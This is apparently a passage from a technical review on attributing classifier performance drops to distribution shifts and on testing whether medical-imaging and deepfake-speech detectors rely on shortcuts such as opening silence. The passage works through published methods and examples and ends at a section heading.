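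In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) studied programs that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using scans of 53 patients from four centres and outlines drawn by seven people. When they tested a program against outlines by someone other than the person who had drawn its training outlines, the average share attributed to annotation was 7.4%, and to image acquisition 1.6%. When they tested on a new centre, the average was 6.5% for acquisition and 2.6% for annotation. In both experiments, the mechanism they had meant to change had the larger share. But the shares varied widely, with spreads of 8.9% and 9.1% around the two larger averages, so the ranking could easily be different for a single pair of annotators or centres.

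### The same drop with the arrow reversed

More data would reduce this noise but not correct a wrong graph. Zhang and colleagues show this with two processes that produce the same loss of performance. To put numbers on their example, suppose a model predicts a quantity Y by halving a measurement X.

In the first process, Y causes X. Y is normally distributed with variance 1, and X is Y plus random noise with variance 1. The mean of Y then rises from 0 to 2. In the second process, X causes Y. X is normally distributed, Y is X plus noise, and the mean of X rises from 0 to 2. The model's mean squared error rises by exactly 1 in both processes. The correct attribution assigns the whole increase to P(Y) in the first process and to P(X) in the second.

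Using the second graph for the first process gives a misleading answer. The model predicts X/2, which is the average Y for a given X in the old data, but in the new data that average is X/2 + 1. The model would do just as well if only P(X) had changed, so the attribution assigns the whole increase in error to P(Y | X). An analyst would conclude that the relation between the measurement and the outcome had changed, although Y still produces X exactly as before. The earlier example of two hospitals has the same ambiguity, since either prevalence or the readers' standards could explain the same table.

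Identifying the mechanism that changed matters even more when the new cases have no labels yet. Leest and colleagues consider a music service that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because customers are listening less, and then more of them will leave. It can also fall because the software fails to match customers to their listening records and enters zeros, even though their behaviour has not changed.

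They simulated both situations and compared two ways of estimating the model's current F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. The first reweights old customers to match the new activity figures, which assumes that the customers have changed. Its average error was 0.01 when they had and 0.16 when the records were faulty. The second assumes that only the recorded values have changed. Its average error was 0.41 when the customers had changed and 0.05 when the records were faulty. When both changes happened together, assuming that performance had stayed the same gave a smaller error (0.06) than the first method (0.11) or the second (0.36).

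### An input-versus-outcome split

Some tools do without a causal graph but give a less detailed breakdown of the drop. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition), which divides a drop between changes in the inputs X and changes in P(Y | X). DISDE needs the classifier and labelled cases from both datasets.

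We can only compare P(Y | X) for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new densities, the shared density is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). A classifier that tries to tell old inputs from new ones supplies the weights. The drop then has three parts:

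- The shared inputs may be harder than the average training input.
- The classifier may make more errors on the same shared inputs, because P(Y | X) has changed.
- The new data may contain difficult inputs that were rare or absent in training.

In one experiment with DISDE, a model predicted employment from census data that left out education. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a change in P(Y | X), which occurred because Maryland's residents have more education. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia data alone raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

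DISDE can also use a network's internal features in place of X. Cai and colleagues did this for FMoW, the satellite images labelled by land use, to see why domain-adversarial training, which trains a network to use features that look alike in the old and new data, had not helped. The training reduced the part of the performance drop that came from changes in the features, but the relation between the features and the labels became less stable, which cancelled the benefit.

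DISDE's split is too coarse to answer our main question. Suppose we represent each recording by its two cues and apply DISDE to detector A when the silence cue has weakened, and to detector B when the line is noisy. In both cases, the three parts are about 3, 10 and 7 percentage points, because DISDE does not use information about where the cues came from.

### Subgroups and label changes

An average can also hide a large drop in one subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a framework for finding such subgroups in two stages. The analyst first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop that matter. The first stage tests whether any subgroup at least that large had a drop at least that large because of changes in the inputs, or because of changes in P(Y | X). If so, the second stage tests whether a change in only a few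 variables can explain the drop.

In the second stage, a set of variables counts as a possible explanation if the test detects no large drop that the set leaves unexplained. With little data, the test has little power, so more possible explanations remain for a person to investigate.

One such investigation found a fault in the data. A model for predicting unplanned returns to hospital lost 6.1% accuracy when Singh and colleagues moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, and 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both kinds of change. The two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently, and after the researchers corrected this, the test for harmful changes in the inputs was no longer significant. The researchers did not need a detailed causal graph, but they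 needed knowledge of the records to find the cause behind the flagged variable.

A newer measure ignores the classifier's performance and compares only the datasets. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains one classifier to guess from the input which dataset a case comes from, and another to guess from the input and the label. The measure, CJSD (Conditional Jensen–Shannon Discrepancy), is the difference between their prediction errors on held-out cases:

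CJSD = CE(E | X) − CE(E | X, Y)

CE is cross-entropy, which is higher when the predicted probabilities fit the answers worse. If the label helps to identify the dataset even when the input is known, P(Y | X) must differ between the two datasets. With equal numbers of cases from each dataset, the measure lies between 0 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

On 202 pairs of datasets, CJSD perfectly separated changes in P(Y | X) from changes in the inputs alone. It can also detect new labelling rules. When Oda swapped two easily confused classes in a region containing 22% of the data, CJSD clearly rose, but monitoring the inputs did not reveal the change because they stayed the same. Differences between real groups of annotators in an image dataset were too small for CJSD to detect.

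Oda calls a change in P(Y | X) a change of mechanism, but in this report's terms that is true only of causal prediction. CJSD would also be above zero in the earlier medical test example, where only the frequency of the disease had changed.

All five methods need labelled cases from both datasets. They differ in what else they need and in what they report:

| Method | Also needs | Reports |
|---|---|---|
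| Mechanism tests (Schrouff and colleagues) | A causal graph | Which mechanisms have changed |
| Shapley attribution (Zhang and colleagues) | A causal graph with every variable recorded, and the classifier | Each mechanism's share of the drop |
| DISDE (Cai and colleagues) | The classifier | How much of the drop comes from the inputs and how much from P(Y given X) |
| SHIFT (Singh and colleagues) | The classifier, and a minimum size for subgroups and drops | Whether any subgroup has lost much accuracy, and which variables may explain it |
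| CJSD (Oda) | Nothing further | How much P(Y given X) differs where the inputs overlap |

### New cases with no counterpart in training

Reweighting can make rare training cases count for more, but it can't create cases that are missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that every value a mechanism can produce in the new data also occurs in the old data. Chest X-rays from a new hospital would violate this assumption if they showed a style of metal token that never appears in the old images.

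The estimates become unreliable well before the overlap disappears. In the example of the detector that needs both cues, 1% of the training fakes have both a long silence and a misread voice trace, compared with 15% of the fakes in the new corpus. Each of these training recordings therefore gets a weight of 15. If the training corpus contains 1,000 fakes, the estimate for 15% of the new fakes depends on only ten recordings.

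Where the new inputs don't overlap with the old ones, the old data doesn't define P(Y | X). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measures of a change in P(Y | X) are then not well defined. DISDE attributes any extra loss on such inputs to a change in the inputs, which is its third part. These inputs contribute zero to CJSD. If the inputs alone show which dataset each example came from, CJSD must be zero even if the labels have changed, so Oda treats a small value as inconclusive when the old and new inputs are easy to tell apart.

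### When a share points to a shortcut

Even with good overlap, attribution can point to a shortcut only if the graph already contains the artefact. Suppose an analyst has not thought of the opening silence and draws only label → recording. The graph then has two mechanisms, P(label) and P(recording | label). Attribution assigns both detector A's drop after the silence changes and detector B's drop on a noisy line entirely to P(recording | label), which gives the analyst no reason to measure the silence.

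If the graph does include the silence, a large share for P(silence | label) is a strong hint of shortcut use, but it can still be wrong. In the earlier example, only the second of the two synthesisers leaves an opening silence. A detector that uses only the voice trace catches 75% of the training fakes, which come equally from both synthesisers, but only 55% of the fakes in a new corpus, which all come from the second.

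Suppose the graph has arrows from the label to the silence and from both to the recording, but no node for the synthesiser. Among fakes with an opening silence, the recordings are the same in both corpora, since they all come from the second synthesiser. Only the mechanism P(silence | label) appears to have changed, because the share of fakes with an opening silence has risen from 50% to 100%. The whole 20-point drop is therefore attributed to this mechanism, although the detector ignores the silence. Adding the synthesiser to the graph would correct the attribution.

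A share of zero does not show that the classifier isn't using a shortcut, because a shortcut gets no share of the drop as long as its link to the label has not changed. To find out whether a classifier uses the silence, we have to test the classifier itself.

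## Testing a trained classifier for dependence on a suspected shortcut

The simplest tests of a classifier leave its inputs unchanged. For each case in a test set, they need only the true label Y, the classifier's prediction Ŷ, and the suspect attribute C, such as the length of the opening silence. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) proposes two such tests, which work on any trained model without retraining it.

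### The partial and the full confounder test

The partial confounder test has the null hypothesis Ŷ ⊥ C | Y, which means that the predictions Ŷ and the attribute C are associated only because both are related to the label Y. Rejecting it is evidence that the predictions also depend on the attribute in some other way. This conditional independence is the right one to test for anti-causal tasks such as fake-speech detection, but other causal graphs can require a different condition.

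The full confounder test has the null hypothesis Ŷ ⊥ Y | C, which means that among cases with the same value of the attribute C, the predictions carry no information about the label. We would expect this from a classifier that relies only on the attribute. Rejecting the null hypothesis is therefore a favorable result, but it rules out only complete reliance on the attribute.

With enough data, the two tests separate the detectors from the earlier example:

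| Detector | Partial test | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| A (silence only) | Rejects | Does not reject |
| B (voice trace only) | Does not reject | Rejects |
| One that uses both cues | Rejects | Rejects |

Neither test would reject the null hypothesis for a detector that guesses at random, so the partial test alone can't show that a classifier is any good.

### How the permutations work

The partial test asks how strong the association between prediction and attribute would be if it came only through the label. It has four steps:

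1. Estimate P(C | Y) from the data. Spisak fits a smooth curve if the attribute is a number and a logistic regression if it is a category.
2. Shuffle the attribute values among the cases in a way that respects P(C | Y), and repeat this many times (1,000 by default).
3. Calculate R² between the predictions and the attribute, for the real data and for each shuffled version.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled versions whose R² is at least as high as the real one.

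The second step works by swapping values between pairs of cases. Cases i and j exchange their values with odds

P(cⱼ | yᵢ) P(cᵢ | yⱼ) / [P(cᵢ | yᵢ) P(cⱼ | yⱼ)]

In the invented speech corpus, 90% of fakes and 10% of real recordings have a short silence. For two fakes, the odds of a swap are 1, so they swap silences half the time. For a fake with a short silence and a real recording with a long one, the odds are (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9), or 1 to 81, so they rarely swap. After many swaps, short silences are still typical of fakes, but which fakes have them is random. Detector A's predictions match the original silences perfectly and the shuffled ones only partly, so the test rejects the null hypothesis.

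The full test shuffles the labels instead, using P(Y | C).

In Spisak's simulations, the partial test's false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5% unless the distributions were extremely skewed. A common alternative, partial Spearman correlation, gave too many false alarms even when the data were only slightly non-normal or nonlinear. With 1,000 cases, when a confounder explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions, the partial test detected it in 94% to 100% of simulations. With 100 cases, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variance for the test to detect it in 75% to 98% of simulations.

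### Results from brain scans

Spisak applied the partial test to a model that predicts people's scores on a reasoning test from brain scans of 999 participants in the Human Connectome Project. One suspect attribute was the acquisition batch, the stage of the project at which a person was scanned. Batch explained 3.2% of the variance in the true scores but 7.1% in the predictions, and the test rejected its null hypothesis (p < 0.0001). It also rejected the null hypothesis for age.

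Spisak then tried two standard corrections. One regresses the attribute out of every input feature, and the other, ComBat, adjusts the features so that batches resemble each other. After either correction, the test found no evidence of bias from batch or age, and the predictions became slightly more accurate. The simulations suggest that, with a sample this large, the test would probably have detected even a small remaining bias.

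ComBat was less successful when Spisak predicted autism diagnoses from scans of 866 people, taken at many imaging centres. The centre explained 1.9% of the variance in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variance in the uncorrected predictions. ComBat raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.75, but the partial test still detected an effect of the centre (p = 0.009), which the AUC alone would not have revealed.

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021), the preprint of the same work, includes a case where the full test did not reject its null hypothesis. After a regression meant to remove the effect of head movement, the autism model's predictions were more strongly related to movement than before, and the full test gave p = 0.1. Spisak suggested that movement might be driving the model almost exclusively. In the journal version, the same correction left no detectable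 movement bias, so the case is more useful as an example of how to interpret the test than as evidence about autism.

*Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (Raimondo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to a much larger sample, 28,088 people from the UK Biobank, using models trained to predict seven sleep traits, such as insomnia and snoring, from 4,677 brain measurements. The partial test indicated that age and sex partly drove the best models for every trait except being a morning or evening person. The full test indicated that age and sex did not fully drive any of the best models.

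That second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models were barely better than chance, with balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.59, and for most traits, models given only age and sex did about as well. In a sample of this size, even a tiny amount of extra information can lead the full test to reject. A p-value measures the evidence that a dependence exists, not its size, so it is worth reporting the gap in predictions too.

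### Checking whether an adjustment worked

A single test can be hard to interpret after someone has tried to remove a confounder. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, therefore check five relations together. Their classifiers detect Parkinson's disease from smartphone sensor data, and the confounder is age, which affects both how people walk and who has the disease. The relations are:

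- prediction and label
- prediction and age
- age and label
- prediction and label, given age
- prediction and age, given the label

Without adjustment, all five pairs should be associated. If an adjustment removed age from the features, only the last pair should become independent. If it instead balanced age between patients and healthy people, by matching or reweighting them, only age and label should become independent.

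The partial confounder test can reject even after matching has removed the association between age and the disease. Older people still walk more slowly, which changes the features and therefore the predictions. But the classifier can't gain from using age as a shortcut in the matched data, because age no longer predicts the disease there.

In Chaibub Neto and colleagues' data, matching produced the expected pattern. Reweighting seemed to as well, but tests for non-linear association showed that age and label were still related. Regressing age out of the features failed because the predictions still depended on age among people with the same label.

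The same work criticises an older method, restricted permutation, which shuffles the labels only among cases with the same attribute value and attributes any remaining association between features and labels to the confounder. Suppose we shuffle the labels this way in the speech corpus. Of the recordings with a short silence, 90% are fake and 82% have a voice trace that indicates a fake. After shuffling, label and trace agree in 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 ≈ 76% of these recordings, and the same is true of recordings with a long silence. The method would therefore attribute much of detector B's success to the silence, which B does not use. Chaibub Neto and colleagues prove for the linear case that the estimate is correct only if the confounder produces all or none of the association between features and labels. *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think* (Sinha and Raamana,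 2025) still uses restricted permutations to measure confounding bias.

### Why no test works for every distribution

Ordinary independence is easy to test, because we can shuffle one variable and see whether the association disappears. Conditional independence can be much harder. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful test is valid for all distributions if the conditioning variable is continuous. A test that gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution that satisfies the independence also detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random 5% of the time.

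*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why conditional independence is hard to test. Two variables each equal the thirtieth decimal place of a random number plus separate random noise. They are strongly associated and appear unrelated to the number. But the number determines the digit, so the variables are independent given the number. A test that doesn't check that digit can't distinguish this case from real conditional dependence.

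The theorem does not apply when the conditioning variable takes only a few values. If every recording is either real or fake, we can test each class separately and combine the results. The problem returns when the label is continuous, like the reasoning score, or when the full confounder test conditions on a continuous attribute such as head movement.

In those cases, a test needs further assumptions. Spisak assumes a good estimate of P(C | Y) but nothing about the distribution of the predictions, which is usually the hardest to describe. Shah and Peters' own test uses regression to predict each of the two variables from the conditioning variable, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size.

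In practice, such tests tend to fail because of errors in their regressions. He and colleagues trace the false alarms of a popular family of tests to these errors. *Conditional independence testing under misspecified inductive biases* (Maia Polo, Sun and Banerjee, 2023) reports an experiment with 250 training cases and 500 variables, in which both the true relations and the fitted models were linear. Even so, one way of fitting the models made the test invalid most of the time, while another controlled false alarms better. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) presents a method for data that arrive over time, which also limits excess false alarms only when its estimates are sufficiently accurate.

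Another approach assumes that cases with similar values of the conditioning variable have similar distributions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) analyses tests that sort such cases into bins and shuffle only within each bin. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, use the data to choose the bins and show that even bins of two cases can give a powerful test if the distributions change smoothly.

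However, binning changes the tested hypothesis from independence given the exact value to independence given the bin. Within a wide bin, two variables can be associated only because both vary with the conditioning variable. A diagnosis is often a very wide bin, since "diseased" covers cases from the mildest to the most severe.

### The portable-scanner false alarm

Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients. Among diseased patients, 80% of those scanned on the portable machine have severe disease, compared with 20% of the rest. A classifier that does not use the type of machine in its predictions finds 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, because severe disease is easier to see.

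| Diseased patients | Portable machine | Other machines |
|---|---|---|
| Share with severe disease | 80% | 20% |
| Severe cases detected | 95% | 95% |
| Mild cases detected | 60% | 60% |
| All cases detected | 88% | 67% |

The last row follows from the others: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88, and 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67. Conditioning on disease leaves a gap of 21 percentage points, so the partial confounder test would wrongly suggest that the classifier uses the machine, even though the gap within each severity level is zero.

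A larger sample makes the test more likely to reject wrongly. With 100 diseased patients in each group, the gap is already more than three standard errors from zero.

We can fix this by conditioning on severity as well, but only if severity is recorded accurately. Suppose the hospital's severity grades are right for 80% of patients, whichever machine was used. Among patients graded severe, 94% of those on the portable machine really are severe, compared with 50% of the others. The classifier detects about 93% of the first group and 78% of the second. The gap is the same size among patients graded mild, so conditioning on these grades reduces the gap between machines only from 21 points to about 15. A remaining gap is weak evidence of shortcut use unless we know how accurate the grades are.

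### When a bad measurement hides a shortcut

Errors in labeling the attribute itself have the opposite effect. Detector A calls a recording fake exactly when the opening silence is short, so among fakes, the true difference in the rate of being called fake between recordings with short and long silences is 100 percentage points. Suppose the analyst uses an automatic tool that classifies the silence correctly in only 60% of recordings and makes its errors at random.

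Among fakes, 93% of the silences recorded as short really are short, but so are 86% of those recorded as long, because nearly all fakes have short silences. The detector therefore flags 93% of one group and 86% of the other, a gap of 7 points instead of the 100 it would be without recording errors. In a sample of 100 fakes, 7 points is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the test would probably miss a detector that uses only the silence.

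A test can also miss a dependence because of what it measures. He and colleagues point out that Shah and Peters' statistic averages over the conditioning variable and captures only linear association. If a long silence raises a detector's fake score for fake recordings and lowers it equally for real ones, the two effects can cancel out in the average. Examining each class separately avoids this cancellation.

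### Decoding an attribute does not show that the model uses it

A classifier may make little use of information in its internal representation, as in the earlier experiment with film descriptions. A second, simple model trained to predict the attribute from that representation may therefore succeed even when the classifier makes little use of the attribute, though many auditors interpret success as a sign of a shortcut.

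*ShortKit-ML* illustrates how common such findings are. It combines more than 20 detection methods, most of which work on representations. On two sets of chest X-rays, several methods flagged sex, age and race in every image network tested. But three of the methods also flagged all of the synthetic data that contained no shortcut. Of the remaining ten methods, between two and five flagged each attribute.

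Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the prediction, don't show whether a classifier uses a shortcut either. Clark and colleagues computed them for their cat and dog classifiers with five popular methods. The maps highlighted the watermark whether it had predicted the animal in the training images, had been equally common on cats and dogs, or had never appeared in training. They looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which is computed from the image alone, without the classifier.

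### Varying how much the model encodes

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, suggest a way to find out whether encoded information matters. Their method, shortcut testing or ShorT, trains many versions of a model that encode the attribute to different degrees and checks whether the model's errors change accordingly. In their main experiment, the models detected effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, and the attribute was age:

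1. Give the network two outputs, one for effusion and one for age, which share the same internal representation.
2. During training, multiply the age output's influence on the representation by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes it discard information about age. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and trained five networks with each, which gave 125 models.
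3. Freeze each representation and train a simple model to predict age from it. The smaller the error in years, the more strongly the network encodes age.
4. Measure how much each network's true-positive and false-positive rates vary with the patient's age.
5. Test whether these two measurements are correlated across the models.

The 125 models varied widely in how strongly they encoded age. A network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the mean age for everyone was wrong by 13.6 years. Most of the models had an age-prediction error between these two values.

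In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. Models that encoded age more strongly had slightly more unequal error rates (absolute correlation 0.22, p = 0.016). Brown and colleagues then increased the age difference to 11.2 years by removing some patients, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation was no longer significant. The method's results therefore changed as expected when they strengthened or weakened the potential shortcut.

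The experiment also shows that decoding age from a model reveals little about how much the model relies on age as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues compared models from which age could be predicted about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's age in models trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the data with the larger age difference.

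Brown and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that detected an enlarged heart, where the models that encoded race more strongly had more unequal errors. Some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original and could replace it. The result was different for a skin model's detection of acne. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, the model encoded age strongly, and its errors varied with age. But changing how strongly the model encoded age had no significant effect on this variation, so they concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause.

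The acne result is better evidence that any effect of age encoding was small than that there was none. The correlation was 0.18 in size (p = 0.075), not much weaker than the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. Whether a correlation of this size is significant also depends on how many models the researchers train.

Unlike the confounder tests, ShorT trains new models, so its result applies to a training procedure and dataset rather than to one finished classifier. It also doesn't measure the size of a shortcut's effect. It works only if the training changes the encoding over a wide range, which Brown and colleagues recommend checking first.

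In principle, the method could help with the portable-scanner false alarm. If a classifier ignores the machine, making the network encode the machine more or less strongly should leave the 21-point gap unchanged. But the machine is correlated with the severity of the disease, so training a network to discard information about the machine may also remove evidence of severity. The gap could then change even though the classifier never used the machine. Brown and colleagues list severity among the complications their method does not yet handle. In their original X-ray data, the models that encoded less about age were slightly fairer but less accurate, as we would expect if they had also lost some useful evidence.

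## Changing the suspected feature and watching the classifier

In unaltered data, a suspected artefact varies along with many other things. A short opening silence may come with a particular synthesiser, and a portable scanner with sicker patients, so we can mistake the effect of something else for an effect of the artefact. We can avoid this by changing the artefact ourselves. If we add the same silence to a recording and change nothing else, any change in the classifier's output must come from that edit.

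Suppose we put a long silence before every fake in the original test set. Of the two invented detectors, A relies only on the silence, so it would go from catching 90% of these fakes to catching none. B relies on the voice trace, so it would still catch 90%. Adding noise to the line would instead make B worse without affecting A.

We can conclude from such a change that a classifier uses a shortcut only if two assumptions hold. The alteration must leave the intrinsic signal readable, because otherwise the classifier may lack evidence. It must also add nothing else that the classifier reacts to, such as an abrupt edge where digital silence meets recorded speech. Both are hard to guarantee with real recordings.

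### Silence as a cue in speech corpora

Silence is an obvious feature to alter because it separates real from fake speech well in some corpora. In the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation data, Elabid and Arar measured a median opening silence of 0.77 seconds in real recordings and 0.05 seconds in fakes. Their simple classifier, which used only the lengths of the opening and closing silences, had an equal error rate of 18.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

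The same classifier was useless on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures, with an error of 49% to 58% depending on how quiet a passage had to be to count as silence. The median opening silence there is zero for real recordings and 0.24 seconds for fakes, so the cue is reversed.

In FakeAVCeleb, a set of real and manipulated videos, the fake audio tends to start with a silence. In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) trained several versions of a detector and then trimmed the opening silence from the test videos. On videos with real pictures and fake audio, the AUC of one version fell from almost 1 to 0.54, close to chance, which suggests that it had relied on the silence. Another version had trained on clips that started at random points in the videos, so the clips often missed the opening silence. Its AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.93.

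The evidence is weaker for DeepSpeak v1, a newer set of videos. Trimming lowered the AUC by 0.04 to 0.09 for two kinds of lip-synced fakes when the detector had not trained on random starting points. But for one kind of manipulated face, where the audio is always real, the change in AUC ranged from −0.09 to +0.10, depending on the training. Klemt and colleagues suspect the fall is a side effect of the shortcut. That would not explain the rise, so trimming probably affects these detectors in other ways too.

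### Five detectors and thirteen alterations

Rubio and colleagues went further and compared many alterations on the same detectors. Each detector passes the sound through XLS-R, a large pretrained speech model, and then through a classifier with an architecture called RawGAT-ST. They trained it in five ways:

- RB-19 learned from ASVspoof 2019, with random distortions added to the training recordings by a tool called RawBoost.
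- RB-19 (frozen) had the same training, except that XLS-R stayed fixed.
- DA-19 learned from the same corpus with a wider range of changes to the recordings, including trimmed silences, echoes, background noise and simulated telephone codecs.
- RB-24 and DA-24 used the RB and DA recipes with training data from ASVspoof 5 added.

They evaluated the detectors on ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021 and ASVspoof 5, but altered recordings only from the first two. ASVspoof 2021 contains speech from the same synthesis systems as ASVspoof 2019, passed through telephone and internet codecs.

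To find candidate shortcuts, they measured eleven acoustic properties of each recording. For each property, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and fake recordings, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and largest when the distributions do not overlap. A property that separates the classes in training but not in later data is a likely shortcut. Silence had this pattern, while measures of signal quality hardly separated the classes anywhere. Adding the ASVspoof 5 training data made silence separate the classes even more strongly in training, because the designers had trimmed silence only from the evaluation data.

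They then altered the test recordings in 13 ways. They added four seconds of digital silence or of noise at the beginning or end, removed a band of frequencies, lowered the sampling rate, added background noise or changed the volume. They applied each alteration once to the fakes alone and once to all recordings. The decision threshold stayed fixed, and the measure of harm was

δ = (cost on altered data − cost on clean data) / cost on clean data

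The cost is a weighted sum of two error rates, the share of real recordings rejected and the share of fakes accepted.

On ASVspoof 2019, RB-19 had a δ of 63.7 with silence before the fakes and 66.0 with noise before them, which Rubio and colleagues attribute to the silence shortcut. For DA-19, the same alterations gave a δ of 0.49 and 0.42, and altering all recordings gave about −0.1, so they describe the DA detectors as "fully decoupled" from silence. RB-24 still had a δ of 18.8 with noise before the fakes. From this they conclude that more data do not remove a shortcut if the new data share the bias.

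Rubio and colleagues interpret two other results differently. Removing the frequencies below 2 kHz from all recordings harmed every detector, and they think this was because it hid legitimate evidence. On ASVspoof 2021, the GSM mobile-phone codec harmed RB-19 and DA-19 about equally (δ of 0.81 and 0.68), and they interpret similar losses like these as a sign of an ordinary change of channel.

### The same results as absolute costs

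A ratio depends heavily on its denominator. RB-19's clean cost was 0.004 and DA-19's was 0.203, so the same absolute increase in cost gives RB-19 a δ about fifty times larger. Rubio and colleagues warn about near-zero denominators and list the clean costs, but they still describe the RB and DA detectors as differing by two orders of magnitude. Multiplying back gives the actual costs for four seconds of opening silence on ASVspoof 2019:

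| Detector | Clean | Silence before fakes | Silence before all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RB-19 (frozen) | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| RB-19 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| DA-19 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| RB-24 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| DA-24 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Silence before the fakes raised RB-19's cost by about 0.25 and DA-19's by about 0.10. The first increase is between two and three times the second, whereas the ratio of the δ values is 130. (RB-19's clean cost is a rounded figure, so its increase could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.29.)

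We can also work out which errors changed. Elabid and Arar list the ASVspoof 2019 weights: rejecting a real recording costs 1, accepting a fake costs 10, and 5% of recordings are assumed to be fake. With the usual normalisation, this gives

cost = 1.9 × share of real recordings rejected + share of fakes accepted

If only the fakes change, the whole increase in cost comes from accepting more of them. The difference between the table's last two columns then gives the effect on real recordings.

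| Detector | Change in fakes accepted | Change in real recordings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| RB-19 (frozen) | +16 points | −3 points |
| RB-19 | +25 points | about 0 |
| DA-19 | +10 points | −6 points |
| RB-24 | +9 points | about 0 |
| DA-24 | −6 points | +16 points |

There is good evidence that RB-19 uses silence as a shortcut. Silence indicates real speech in its training data, and adding silence made it accept a quarter of the fakes. Some other large changes had little effect, such as removing the frequencies from 2 to 5 kHz or from 5 to 8 kHz, which changed its cost by about 0.001.

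DA-19 still relies on silence, though less. Adding silence made it more likely to call any recording real, as expected if it used the shortcut. Its weighted error fell when all recordings had the silence because the gain on real recordings, which carry more weight, exceeded the loss on fakes. Someone looking only at that total could conclude that silence does no harm and miss the dependence.

DA-24 reacted in the opposite direction. When noise replaced silence, it rejected about 38 percentage points more real recordings, and its cost rose from 0.26 to 0.91. This shows that DA-24 is sensitive to padding, but the cause can't be the shortcut from ASVspoof 2019, which would have pushed its answers towards "real".

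The conclusion about more data also needs qualifying. Noise before the fakes raised the cost by 0.26 for RB-19 and 0.11 for RB-24. RB-24, which had more training data, therefore still depended on the opening of the recording, but less than half as much as RB-19. Its increase was only slightly larger than DA-19's 0.09.

Removing the low frequencies also gives a different ranking. RB-19 had the second-highest δ of the five, at 33, but the lowest cost after the cut, at 0.14. DA-19 and the frozen RB-19 had the highest costs, about 1.8. These two rejected roughly 90 percentage points more of the real recordings, while fakes became slightly easier to catch. The cut may have removed evidence of real speech, as Rubio and colleagues think, or it may have produced recordings unlike any real speech in the training data, which the detectors then classified as fake. All five detectors got worse, but this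 could happen under either explanation, since all five were trained on ASVspoof 2019 and could have picked up the same tendency there.

### Comparing silence and codecs in one corpus

The contrast between silence and codecs compares results from different corpora, because the extreme silence results come from ASVspoof 2019 and the codec results from ASVspoof 2021. Using 2021 for both makes the contrast much smaller:

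| Alteration on ASVspoof 2021 | δ for RB-19 | δ for DA-19 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence before fakes | 0.57 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| Noise before fakes | 0.67 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| GSM codec | 0.81 | 0.68 | 1.2 |

Adding silence before the fakes raised the two detectors' costs by 0.17 and 0.13 in absolute terms. The real recordings in ASVspoof 2021 had already lost their opening silence, so the cue was weaker to begin with. Adding silence to all the recordings even lowered both detectors' costs, perhaps because it made the real ones more like those used in training.

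Codec losses were not equal across all the detectors either. The δ for GSM reached 4.06 in one set-up, five times RB-19's value.

Comparing detectors in this way is a poor test for a channel effect. DA-19 was trained on simulated codecs, so we would expect it to perform better than RB-19 even if neither used a shortcut. If two detectors had learned the same shortcut, their performance would drop about equally when it failed. A better reason to call the codec a channel effect is that it is unrelated to the label, which an analyst can check from how the corpus was made.

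### Did the detector still receive the voice?

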